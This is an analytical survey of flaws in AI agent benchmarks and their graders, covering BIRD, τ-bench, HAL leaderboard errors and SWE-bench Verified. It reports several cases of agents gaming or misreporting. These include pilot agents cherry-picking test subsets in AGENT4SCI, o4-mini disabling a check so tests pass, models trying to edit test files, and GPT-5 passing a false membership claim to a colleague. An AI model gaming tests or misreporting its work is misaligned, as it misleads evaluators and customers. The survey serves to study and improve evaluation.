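Which outcome items apply depends on how the benchmark grades, so the checklist groups them by method.

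| Grading method | What the designer should ensure | Main faults prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the whole answer to a key | The grader accepts equivalent wordings and harmless extra words | False fails |
| Looking for the key inside a longer answer | As above; it also notices negation, resists answers that list every possibility, and uses keys that are hard to guess | Both |
| Using a language model as judge | There is evidence of the judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people; the judge resists manipulation | Both |
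| Unit tests, which check single functions | Someone has verified the tests and measured their quality | Both |
| Fuzz tests, which compare the code with a reference on generated inputs | Inputs include edge cases, cover all relevant variations and affect the output | False passes |
| End-to-end tests, which run a whole user workflow | As for unit tests; the tests also exercise every relevant part and give stable results | Both |
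| Comparing the final state of the environment | The key includes every state that success can produce; the grader also checks things that should not change; trivial changes don't match | Both |
| Extracting and matching a final answer | The instruction states the format; guessing rarely works | Both |
| Scoring by a quality metric when no right answer exists | An agent can't raise the metric without doing the work | False passes |

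The items for string matching can conflict. A grader that accepts only "Tuesday" will fail an agent that writes "It was a Tuesday", but one that allows extra words may pass an agent that names all seven days. Designers who fix only the reported fault can easily create the opposite one.

In fuzz testing, the number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. A thousand random dates from 2023 would not reveal the fault in the calendar library, because 2023 was not a leap year. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example from machine learning. The function relu turns every negative number into zero, so if the generated inputs are all negative, a program that always returns zero will match the reference.

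Several items require evidence without setting a standard for it. A designer can meet the requirement to document a judge's accuracy by reporting that a language-model judge agrees with people 70% of the time, though such a judge could make a benchmark's scores unreliable. The checklist also suggests code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, as an objective measure of unit tests. But a test can run the weekday function on 29 February without checking the answer. Both items are useful prompts, but a benchmark can satisfy them and still have a bad grader.

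### Thirteen items on reporting

Zhu and colleagues accept that some flaws will remain, particularly where a grader depends on tests or a language model. The reporting items are meant to help readers judge how much those flaws matter.

Six items cover openness and purpose. Designers should publish at least part of the data, publish the evaluation software, guard against contamination (for example, by keeping a private test set), and plan to update the tasks. They should also explain how the tasks relate to the ability they want to measure, and say whether a score describes a model or a whole agent. Publishing tasks conflicts with protecting them from contamination, which is why partial release is enough. BIRD, the database-query benchmark discussed below, publishes its training and development sets but keeps its test set private.

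Under three items, designers should describe what they did to prevent and correct known flaws, discuss the effect the remaining flaws might have, and quantify that effect. The final four items help readers interpret results. For these, they should report statistical uncertainty, explain how to read scores in light of the flaws, and include results for a non-AI baseline, such as human experts, and for a trivial agent.

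### What the ten benchmarks scored

The item-by-item scores that Zhu and colleagues published add up as follows.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Task items met | Outcome items met | Reporting items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solves security-competition challenges | 10 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 9 of 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs bugs in real code repositories | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 13 |
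| τ-bench | Serves airline and shop customers | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| MLE-bench | Enters past machine-learning competitions | 9 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 12 of 13 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 13 |
| KernelBench | Writes fast code for graphics processors | 8 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
| OSWorld | Operates desktop software | 8 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 13 |
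| GAIA | Answers questions using tools | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 13 |
| BIRD | Turns questions into database queries | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 13 |
| WebArena | Completes tasks on copies of websites | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 13 |

A benchmark violates a condition if it misses even one item. By that rule, seven of the ten benchmarks violate task validity, seven violate outcome validity, and all ten fall short on reporting. Only Cybench fully meets both validity conditions, and its lead author also co-wrote the checklist.

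The reporting results are the easiest to accept because anyone can check whether a paper contains a confidence interval. Only MLE-bench reported statistical uncertainty. Nine of the ten benchmarks reported no result for a trivial agent, although one costs almost nothing to run. GAIA got the point for this item because it included the results of a plain search engine.

The validity counts are harder to interpret, because every item has the same weight. Seven of the ten benchmarks violate task validity. MLE-bench is one of them only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. That might delay a capable agent by a few minutes, and the agent could probably look the versions up. Cybench got its point for tool versions because an agent could do that. SWE-Lancer is also one of the seven, because an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs. MLE-bench's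 task score is 9 out of 10, and SWE-Lancer's is 8.

The number of applicable items also varies widely. All three benchmarks with perfect outcome scores had only one or two applicable outcome items, while WebArena, which combines several grading methods, had ten and therefore more chances to miss one. Task items that don't apply count as satisfied, so eight benchmarks get two points for handling outside services correctly even though they use none.

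Some individual scores are also debatable:

- WebArena lost the task point for exploitable weaknesses because a do-nothing agent passes some of its tasks. τ-bench kept that point, although a do-nothing agent passes far more of its airline tasks.
- SWE-Lancer's exposed test files cost it two task points, one for isolation and one for exploitable weaknesses. KernelBench also exposed its answers to agents, but it lost only the point for isolation.
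- The main text says that WebArena's designers did not validate their language-model judge. The appendix awards WebArena the point for validating it.
- SWE-bench Verified gets the point for verified test cases, with the explanation that the paper "does not mention any verification process".

Mistakes like these are normal when people score hundreds of items by hand. They don't cast doubt on the specific flaws that the team found, but they do make small differences between totals meaningless. Someone deciding whether to trust a score needs to know how far each flaw moves it, which a count of missed items doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues measured this for several of the flaws they found, and the effects ranged from a point or two on WebArena to the entire score on SWE-Lancer.

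### Correcting a score for grading errors: BIRD

To show what good reporting looks like, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the documentation of BIRD to meet all 13 reporting items. BIRD tests whether an agent can translate a question in ordinary English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The grader runs the agent's query and a human-written reference query on the same database. The agent passes if the results match.

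This can go wrong even when the reference query is reasonable. One task is to find details of the country with the smallest population. A query can return every country tied for smallest or just one of them, and both answer the question. If there is a tie, the results differ, and the grader marks the query the annotator did not choose as wrong.

Often, though, the reference query is wrong. The model documentation puts the share at 11.65%, based on a check of 500 questions by the company Arcwise. It then estimates how such errors affect the scores on BIRD's leaderboard, where the top agent, CHASE-SQL with Google's Gemini, had passed 74.9% of the questions. The method used for this estimate probably moves the score in the wrong direction, although it looks natural.

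The starting point is the pass-rate formula from the first section, where *p* is the true success rate, *f* the share of successes that the grader fails and *g* the share of failures that it passes. With *q* for the observed pass rate,

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

Solving for the true success rate gives

p = (q − g) / (1 − f − g).

One observed number, *q*, can't determine *p* without values for both *f* and *g*. An overall error rate *e* supplies neither. Zhu and colleagues use the formula

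μ = e + (1 − 2e)p₀,

where p₀ is the observed pass rate and μ the estimate of the true one. Written out, this is p₀(1 − e) + (1 − p₀)e. It takes the observed passes and removes a share *e* of them as false, then takes the observed fails and adds a share *e* of them back as real successes. The assumption is that a pass is as likely to be wrong as a fail.

For an agent that passed 749 of 1,000 questions, the formula removes 87 passes and counts 29 fails as passes, leaving 691. This applies the 11.65% error rate to the observed passes and fails. One could just as well assume that the grader errs at that rate on true successes and true failures, which would give an estimate of about 825 true successes instead of 691. The grader would wrongly fail 96 of those successes and wrongly pass 20 of the 175 true failures, producing the observed 749.

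| Assumption | Calculation | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of fails are wrong | 0.749 × 0.8835 + 0.251 × 0.1165 | 69% |
| The grader passes 11.65% of failures and fails no successes | (0.749 − 0.1165) / 0.8835 | 72% |
| The grader fails 11.65% of successes and passes 11.65% of failures | (0.749 − 0.1165) / (1 − 0.233) | 82% |
| The grader fails 11.65% of successes and passes no failures | 0.749 / 0.8835 | 85% |

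So the same error rate can lower the score by six points or raise it by ten, depending on the assumption. The model documentation gives a 95% confidence interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, but this accounts only for the limited number of questions. The choice of assumption matters far more, and two of the four estimates in the table lie well outside the interval.

The assumption behind the 69% is doubtful. It pulls every score towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak agents. T5-Base, a small older model at the bottom of the leaderboard, rises from 6.3% to about 16%. The documentation also reports that an agent that does nothing scores 0% on BIRD, and cites this as confirmation that the grader is sound, but the formula gives that agent a true success rate of 11.65%.

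For a good agent, BIRD's grader probably produces more false fails than false passes. When the reference query is wrong, a correct query will usually return a different result and fail. A false pass occurs when the agent makes the same mistake as the annotator, or makes another mistake that doesn't affect the result on the data used, and both do happen.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026), who also led the work on the checklist, re-examined the set of questions that Arcwise had checked. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model tested each reference query against the database and wrote a report, and human SQL experts decided every case it flagged. The experts then searched for similar errors elsewhere and added the ones that Arcwise had found. Of the 498 distinct questions, 263 (52.8%) had an annotation error. In one case, the annotator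 had treated "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as meaning grades 1 to 12.

That is more than four times the checklist's figure. Part of the gap arises because Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions and wrong background information as well as wrong queries. They put the rate in Arcwise's audit at 32.3%, or 161 questions. The checklist's 11.65% matches 58 of 498 questions, so it may cover only the clearest errors in the queries. The checklist's example also calls the 500 questions a random sample, but Jin and Zhu say BIRD's designers chose them carefully.

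When the error rate is above one half, the formula ranks agents with lower observed scores above those with higher ones. At *e* = 0.528, it turns an observed 74.9% into 48.6% and an observed 20% into 51.7%. This happens because the formula treats every faulty annotation as a faulty verdict. An agent that answers wrongly will usually fail even if the key is wrong, and in those cases the verdict is still correct.

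Jin and Zhu then measured the effect on scores directly. They drew 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran the 16 open-source leaderboard agents they could reproduce. After the corrections, twelve agents scored higher and four scored lower. The agent CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%. The checklist's formula, using the 11.65% figure, would have lowered CHESS's score to 59%.

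Some of that gain comes from easier tasks rather than corrected grading, because the experts also rewrote unclear questions. A fairer comparison uses the questions where they changed only the reference query. On these, CHESS gained 12 passes and lost one, and for 11 of the 12 gains its original query already matched the corrected reference. Even SFT CodeS-15B, the agent whose overall score fell the most, gained six passes and lost three. In two of the three losses, it had made the same mistake as the annotator. For both agents, errors in the reference queries had mostly caused correct answers to fail, so their original scores on these questions were too low.

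Adjusting the scores with a single error rate couldn't have repaired the ranking either, because a formula that treats all agents alike leaves their order unchanged. Correcting the questions moved CHESS from seventh to joint first and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only 100 questions and 16 agents, some of this reshuffling must be noise. But before the corrections, the ranking on the same 100 questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample can't account for most of it.

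A designer who wants to correct a score should therefore audit pass/fail verdicts as well as answer keys. Reviewing samples of an agent's passes and fails estimates the share of each that is wrong, and the two shares can differ. If 3% of the passes and 30% of the fails were wrong, a 74.9% pass rate would become 0.749 × 0.97 + 0.251 × 0.30, or about 80%. The audit has to be repeated for each agent. Under the current checklist, a benchmark gets the point for quantitative analysis of its flaws even if the analysis is wrong.

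### A benchmark that applied the checklist

AGENT4SCI, released in October 2026, shows how designers can use the checklist from the start. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, built it from 20 published benchmarks that scientists use to compare machine-learning models on tasks such as predicting forest carbon or finding dead trees in aerial photographs. An agent receives the best published model and has 12 hours and eight processors to improve it.

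Zhong and colleagues began with a pilot in which agents worked directly on the original researchers' code and data. On five of the 12 tasks, agents produced scores that did not reflect real improvement, for instance by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set or using test data to choose a model. Zhong and colleagues attribute much of this to the research code, which often lacks a clear definition of the metric, a fixed data split or a complete evaluation script, so agents could produce such scores without intending to cheat.

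For the final design, the team first reproduced each published result, and two reviewers checked every task. During a test, the agent being tested works with only the training and validation data. A separate agent runs the submitted model on the test data, and a third audits the transcript for signs of gaming. The auditors flagged none of the runs by the four agents tested this way.

The value of that clean record depends on how well the auditors detect gaming. Zhong and colleagues gave the five known cases from the pilot to auditors from three model families, and all three caught all five. The three auditors also re-examined 40 of the main runs, with no disagreements, and people agreed with the verdicts in 15 reports on clean runs. This is better evidence than most benchmarks offer for an AI judge, but the five known cases were severe, and the team acknowledges that the auditors could have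 missed subtler gaming.

Isolation is also less complete than the protocol suggests. The selection rules require each benchmark's data to be public, so keeping the test set from the agent depends on an instruction not to download it and on an auditor.

An appendix discusses the checklist in two paragraphs without scoring each item, so a reader can't compare AGENT4SCI with the ten benchmarks in the table. It names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. It also points to a baseline that serves much the same purpose as a trivial agent. An idle agent would return the published model and show zero improvement, which is uninformative. Zhong and colleagues instead restricted an agent to automated tuning of the model's settings. Comparing its improvement with the unrestricted agent's shows how much of a score requires more than routine adjustment. On two of the six benchmarks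 where they tried this, tuning alone achieved roughly half of the unrestricted agent's improvement, and on the other four it usually achieved much less.

### What benchmark papers disclose

The reporting items describe the benchmark, but they don't cover how someone obtained a particular score on it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from a case where this information mattered. They had found two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what was nominally the same model. The scores came from reports that used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not decide which score to cite.

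An audit published in May 2026 covered 12 well-known benchmark papers, eight for agents and four for static tests. Each paper was scored on five fields: the exact version of the benchmark and grader, the harness, the model settings, the cost of the run, and a breakdown of failures by type. A field scored 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static papers 0.66.

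The harness field, which doesn't apply to static tests, slightly raises the agent papers' average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, although they suggest that it lowers the average. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on this field, and without it their overall average would fall to 0.36. They score lower overall than the static papers because of the other fields. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, while the static papers averaged 0.50 on cost. The agent papers also did worse on identifying the version (0.56 against 1.00) and on breaking down failures (0.31 against 0.62). They did slightly better on model settings.

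The checklist requires a setup that doesn't change. Designers often distribute an environment as a container image, a packaged copy of a machine and its software. The publisher can later attach an image's name to different contents, but its digest is a code computed from the contents, so it changes when they do. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest, so a researcher who follows the same instructions a year later may unknowingly test an agent in a different environment.

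The disclosure audit and the checklist's reporting items measure different things, and their results can differ sharply. MLE-bench met 12 of the 13 reporting items but scored only 0.30 in the audit. Part of the difference arises because the checklist has no item for cost or for the exact environment image. The rest probably comes from how the audit was done, since the web version of the MLE-bench paper failed to load and the auditor scored it from the abstract and the code repository. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and several decisions were close. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness, but it had tested language models without an agent harness, so the field could as easily have counted as not applicable.

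## τ-bench: an agent that does nothing and passes

τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can serve customers while keeping to a company's written rules. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. The original version, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, had 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task a language model plays a customer with a hidden brief. The agent talks to this simulated customer, looks up records, and uses its tools to change orders or bookings where the rules allow it.

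At the end of the conversation, the grader compares the database with the one that a reference solution would have produced. In some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text. This is a good test of a flight booking, because an agent is unlikely to choose the right flights, passengers and payment method by accident. But it works poorly when the right response is to change nothing, because an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged.

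### Refusals and silence

Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse the request. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task doesn't require the agent's reply to contain any particular text. An agent that ends the session without replying also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. An agent that misread the policy and refused for a made-up reason would pass too.

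To measure the effect, they used two trivial agents, one that did nothing and one that output all the data. The table compares these agents' scores with those of an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out.

| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Retail tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o with tools | about 35% | about 61% |

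The agent that outputs the whole database passes a few extra tasks because the text they require is very short, such as "4", and is bound to appear in the database.

The idle agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. GPT-4o scored lower, so in some attempts at those 19 tasks it must have changed the database when it should have left it alone. The tasks can therefore be used to detect agents that give in to a customer, but an agent that carefully refuses gets the same score as one that says nothing.

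τ-bench's measure of reliability makes the idle agent look even better. This measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o fell from about 61% on one attempt to about 25% on eight in the retail tasks. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its score is the same for any k.

The problem persisted with stronger models. In March 2026, the *TAU-bench Airline* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, listed 26 results. Thirteen were below the do-nothing agent's 38%, and the best was 56%. Correcting for guessing, with 38% as the chance score, rescales that 56% to 0.29. This correction is too harsh on agents that checked the rules before refusing, but the grades don't show which agents did so.

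### One flaw with two possible repairs

Zhu and colleagues classify the idle agent's pass as a failure of both task validity and outcome validity. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post about the checklist, in effect does the same. The right label depends on what counts as success at the refund task, and the choice matters to a designer because each definition of success requires a different fix.

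If success means an unchanged database, the grader correctly passed the idle agent, and the designer has to change the task. For instance, the customer could ask for the refund and, once refused, ask to add a suitcase to the same booking, which the rules allow. The correct database would then record the added suitcase, so the idle agent would fail without any change to the grader.

If success means establishing that the ticket is non-refundable and telling the customer so, the designer has to change the grader. The grader could simply search the agent's messages for the word "non-refundable", but an agent that outputs everything might pass too. The grader could also require that the agent looked up the relevant record.

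*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a case in which requiring a lookup was not enough. A customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded the maximum compensation. According to the paper, the grader checked only that the agent had retrieved her profile and left the database unchanged. GPT-5 retrieved the profile, which listed her membership as "regular", then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. It passed. The lookup check does fix the reported flaw, because an idle agent would have failed this task, but it doesn't show that the agent used what it read.

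The second definition fits τ-bench better, since a forbidden request is meant to test whether the agent recognises it as forbidden. On that view, the flaw is one of outcome validity, and adding a suitcase would only partly fix it, because an agent that refused the refund for a bad reason would still pass.

A grader that compares databases can also fail an agent that serves the customer well. In another case from Cao and colleagues, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change the flight, then to add insurance. The rules forbade all three. GPT-5 declined each request and offered a new booking, which the rules permit. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. It passed because the database was unchanged. If it had made the booking, the grader would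 have failed it, even though the task's written criteria required only that the agent not cancel or change the original reservation.

A similar failure occurred on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation. The policy barred passengers from modifying basic economy flights, but it let them change cabin class, and flights in other classes could be modified. The model could therefore make a change within the rules where the grader required a refusal. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that no route to a modification was acceptable, the behaviour stopped. The simplest repair was to the policy, which had left unclear when the model should refuse.

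### Grading the procedure

A grader could look beyond the database to everything the agent said and did. Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, call this *procedure-aware evaluation*. They had three models attempt τ-bench's airline and retail tasks four times each, and counted a pass only if the attempt also met six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
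- What it said about the policy was true.
- What it said it had done matched its tool calls.
- The data it reported matched what the tools had returned.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions or explained why it couldn't.

GPT-5 read the full transcript and scored each of the six conditions 1 or 0. The new result is the original score multiplied by all six of these, so a single violation turns a pass into a fail.

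| Model | Domain | Original pass rate | Pass rate with the six conditions | Share of passes cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the retail tasks under the original grading but lower under the stricter grading. No model met all the conditions in all four attempts on more than 24% of the tasks in either domain.

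The judge was mostly right about the violations it reported. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that it had cancelled and confirmed between 94% and 95% of the cancellations for each model. Restoring the remaining passes would lower the airline figures only slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. These checks are much less informative about violations the judge missed. GPT-5 judged its own transcripts as well as the other models', and if it was lenient towards itself, its airline figure of 27% is too low.

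The best argument for grading procedure is that some of these violations hurt the customer directly. Mistral charged one customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. Kimi gave another a departure time of 5 pm for a flight that left at 11 pm. The final database passed the grader's check in both cases, but neither customer was served well. A false departure time is arguably part of the result, and it counts as "procedure" only because the grader doesn't check it.

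Grading the agent's procedure can also catch the idle agent, but only narrowly. The first four conditions, as Cao and colleagues define them, rule out forbidden actions and false statements, and an agent that does and says nothing avoids both. A judge might fault it for skipping a required check, but otherwise it fails only because it ignored the customer's questions. A procedural grader made up entirely of prohibitions would have the same flaw as the database check.

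However, a single pass-or-fail gate penalises a trivial slip as heavily as a serious one. Kimi lost a pass for saying that basic economy tickets can't be changed without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades, just as Mistral did for inventing a flight. Some violations weren't the agent's fault, as when the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act. The method also needs a written policy to check against. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't assess the unwritten norms of a profession or detect faulty reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour.

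The gated score is also less informative, because it gives a zero both to an agent that books the right flight but misquotes the baggage rules and to one that can't book flights, though the two need different remedies. Sediqin and colleagues avoid this in their audits by leaving the benchmark's score unchanged and reporting next to it whether each pass was earned. On their set of professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four of their checks. The case for checking procedure is strong in customer service, where the rules are written down and a false statement can cost someone money. But the original score should stay visible, because the difference between it and the gated score shows how much of the problem lies in the agent's conduct.

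### Attempts that never reached the grader

A good grading rule doesn't help if the grader doesn't run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this problem on HAL's airline leaderboard. HAL had tested nine models with two harnesses, one written for τ-bench, called Tool-Calling, and an all-purpose one called Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. This made it look as if a general-purpose agent did much worse on a specialised benchmark.

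τ-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or when the simulated customer replies with the closing marker. Generalist typically did its work, sent one last message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the marker, so the grader never ran, and HAL stored the attempt as a failure. The grader had reached 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of Generalist's.

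Liu replayed the recorded tool calls and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded attempts. Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43% while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which closed the gap between them.

An agent that does nothing could potentially have achieved most of that gain, because most of it came from tasks that only require reading the database, which the grader passes whenever the database is unchanged. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passed attempts on those tasks included the required change among the agent's own tool calls, so they were real successes that had been recorded as failures. The corrected comparison is fairer because the same lenient grading now applies to both harnesses on read-only tasks, but neither score is a clean measure of ability.

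The harnesses tied overall, but Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, though each of its figures comes from only 40 to 82 attempts. The harnesses also differ in how many steps they allow and in how the agent gets the airline's policy.

A second error affects anyone who uses HAL's archive to check what procedure an agent followed. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final database by running the reference solution in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds those actions to its list of actions taken, and HAL saved the list as the agent's own. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, an agent that had used no tools appears to have carried out the entire reference solution. Cao and colleagues ran their own attempts, but a reviewer working from HAL's list could credit an agent that did nothing with the grader's actions.

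HAL's costs were wrong too. Its software had counted some model calls twice, exactly doubling the recorded usage in 70 of 134 runs.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors and added notices to the leaderboard in October 2026, within five weeks of Liu's report. The airline page now describes the Generalist scores as lower bounds that readers can't directly compare with Tool-Calling's. The archived records are unchanged. Liu's audit also needed correcting, because its first version missed 73 graded Generalist attempts in which the grader's actions appeared in the middle of the record.

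The Agentic Benchmark Checklist would probably not have revealed the missing grades, because it covers the grading rule, which was applied correctly to every attempt that was graded. Liu proposes that leaderboards show the share of attempts graded beside each score. An entry reading "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%" would have immediately shown readers that 49% of attempts were ungraded.

### Corrections and successors

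Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide someone else through part of the work. It is unclear whether an idle agent can still pass tasks in the new version. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that a pass in τ²-Bench's airline and retail domains depends on the final database and on whether the agent conveyed the required information. By that description, an idle agent would still pass any task that involves a forbidden request and requires no information. A lookup check like the one in the Gold-member case would make the idle agent fail, if the evaluator's version counts that check towards the score. Anyone who reports an airline score can find out by running an idle agent on the same version.

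The tasks had other faults. HAL's *Benchmark* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions, and offers the other 26 as a subset. Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026, with new tests of voice agents and of searching company documents. Sierra's *τ-Bench* repository page lists more than 75 corrected tasks in this release, and Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) gives a total of 375 tasks. These corrections should reduce false fails, but correcting the answer key can't stop an agent that does nothing from passing tasks where the correct answer is an unchanged database.

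Corrections also make old and new scores hard to compare. Release 1.0.0 of the benchmark's software changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places in the ranking. A later correction to the code that grades the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. For this later correction, the maintainers had warned users and published the scores from before and after.

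Re-grading can also go wrong without an obvious sign. For four telecom files, the re-grading command misread how the attempts had been recorded and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so the customer's recorded actions had no effect. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command still printed a score for each file. A volunteer had written a fix, but the maintainers had not adopted it by 3 November 2026. They had also not replied by then to Liu's report about the grader's actions in τ-bench's records.

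AIMS's *tau2-bench* page, part of a Stanford database of test results, lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. That label fits the telecom tasks better than the airline tasks. In a run by Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5 passed 94% of the telecom tasks but 58% of the airline tasks. Many of the original airline tasks were faulty, so some of that shortfall may come from the benchmark. Results from release 2.0.0 are on a separate leaderboard tab from those of earlier versions, with a warning that the two sets are not comparable.

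## SWE-bench Verified: tests too weak, tests too strict, and fixes that can be looked up

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must repair real faults in open-source software. After its release in August 2024, AI companies adopted it as their standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. By then researchers had shown that its tests passed some faulty repairs and failed some correct ones, and that agents could sometimes find or remember the original fix.

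### Where the tasks came from

The parent benchmark, SWE-bench, came out in 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task pairs an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) with the *pull request* in which a programmer submitted code to resolve it. Researchers call the accepted code the *gold patch*. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the agent receives only the text of the issue and the project's code before the fix.

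The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the agent's fix broke something else. The agent has to pass every test in both sets.

The tests that check the repair came with the pull request. Its author wrote them to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate other people's mistakes or solutions. A grader built from such tests can easily pass wrong repairs and fail correct ones.

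In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove the bad tasks by having 93 professional developers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one independently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists the faults they were worried about: tests that demanded unstated details, vague issue descriptions, and tests that could fail because of how the machine was set up. The 500 problems that passed the review became SWE-bench Verified.

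All three of those faults lower scores, whereas tests that are too weak raise them. Weak tests are also harder for a reviewer to spot, because the reviewer has to imagine wrong fixes that nobody has written yet.

### Tests that pass faulty repairs

By the end of 2024, dozens of agents had attempted the benchmark. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the agents' patches to look for weak tests. For each task, GPT-4o read the issue, the code and the existing tests, then wrote more tests. The team ran these on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If an agent's patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had missed an error.

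One example comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its PolyFit function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue was a request to make it handle missing data. The original test covered only data with values missing from both x and y.

An agent from IBM wrote code that drops missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists differ in length. If there are five pairs and the third is missing both values, four values remain in each list and the code continues. If only the third x is missing, four x values and five y values remain, and the code stops with an error. The gold patch handles this case, and the new test, in which only x has gaps, exposed the difference. A worse failure is possible if one x and a y from a different pair are missing. The lists would then be equally long, so the length check wouldn't stop the code from matching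 x values with the wrong y values.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks, 5.2% of the benchmark, with tests that were too weak. Agents had produced 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of the patches (15.7%) were wrong.

They also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. It misread entries that spanned more than one line, and in one task it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. As a result, 271 of the 500 tasks had errors in the list of tests that a repair had to pass. Most of these errors did not change the verdicts, but correcting them exposed 79 wrong passes. With both corrections, the total number of wrong passes was 169.

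That averages fewer than four wrong passes per agent across the 45 agents in the analysis, or less than one percentage point each. But the scores were so close that removing them changed the rank of 11 entries. Amazon Q Developer Agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

The true number of false passes was probably higher, because the method only covered the tasks with at least one passing patch to compare with the gold patch (about 82%), and GPT-4o will have missed some cases that a better test writer would have thought of.

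Transcripts can reveal when an agent has passed the tests by working around a problem instead of fixing it. CAISI searched the transcripts of five models' attempts at 498 of the tasks for repairs that passed the tests but would clearly fail in the real project. It found five such repairs, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. In one, an internal check was failing because some keys and values overlapped. The issue suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check.

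All five models also tried to edit the tests on at least one task. This never worked, because the grader restores the test files before running them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool that got a near-perfect score despite this protection, without solving a single task.

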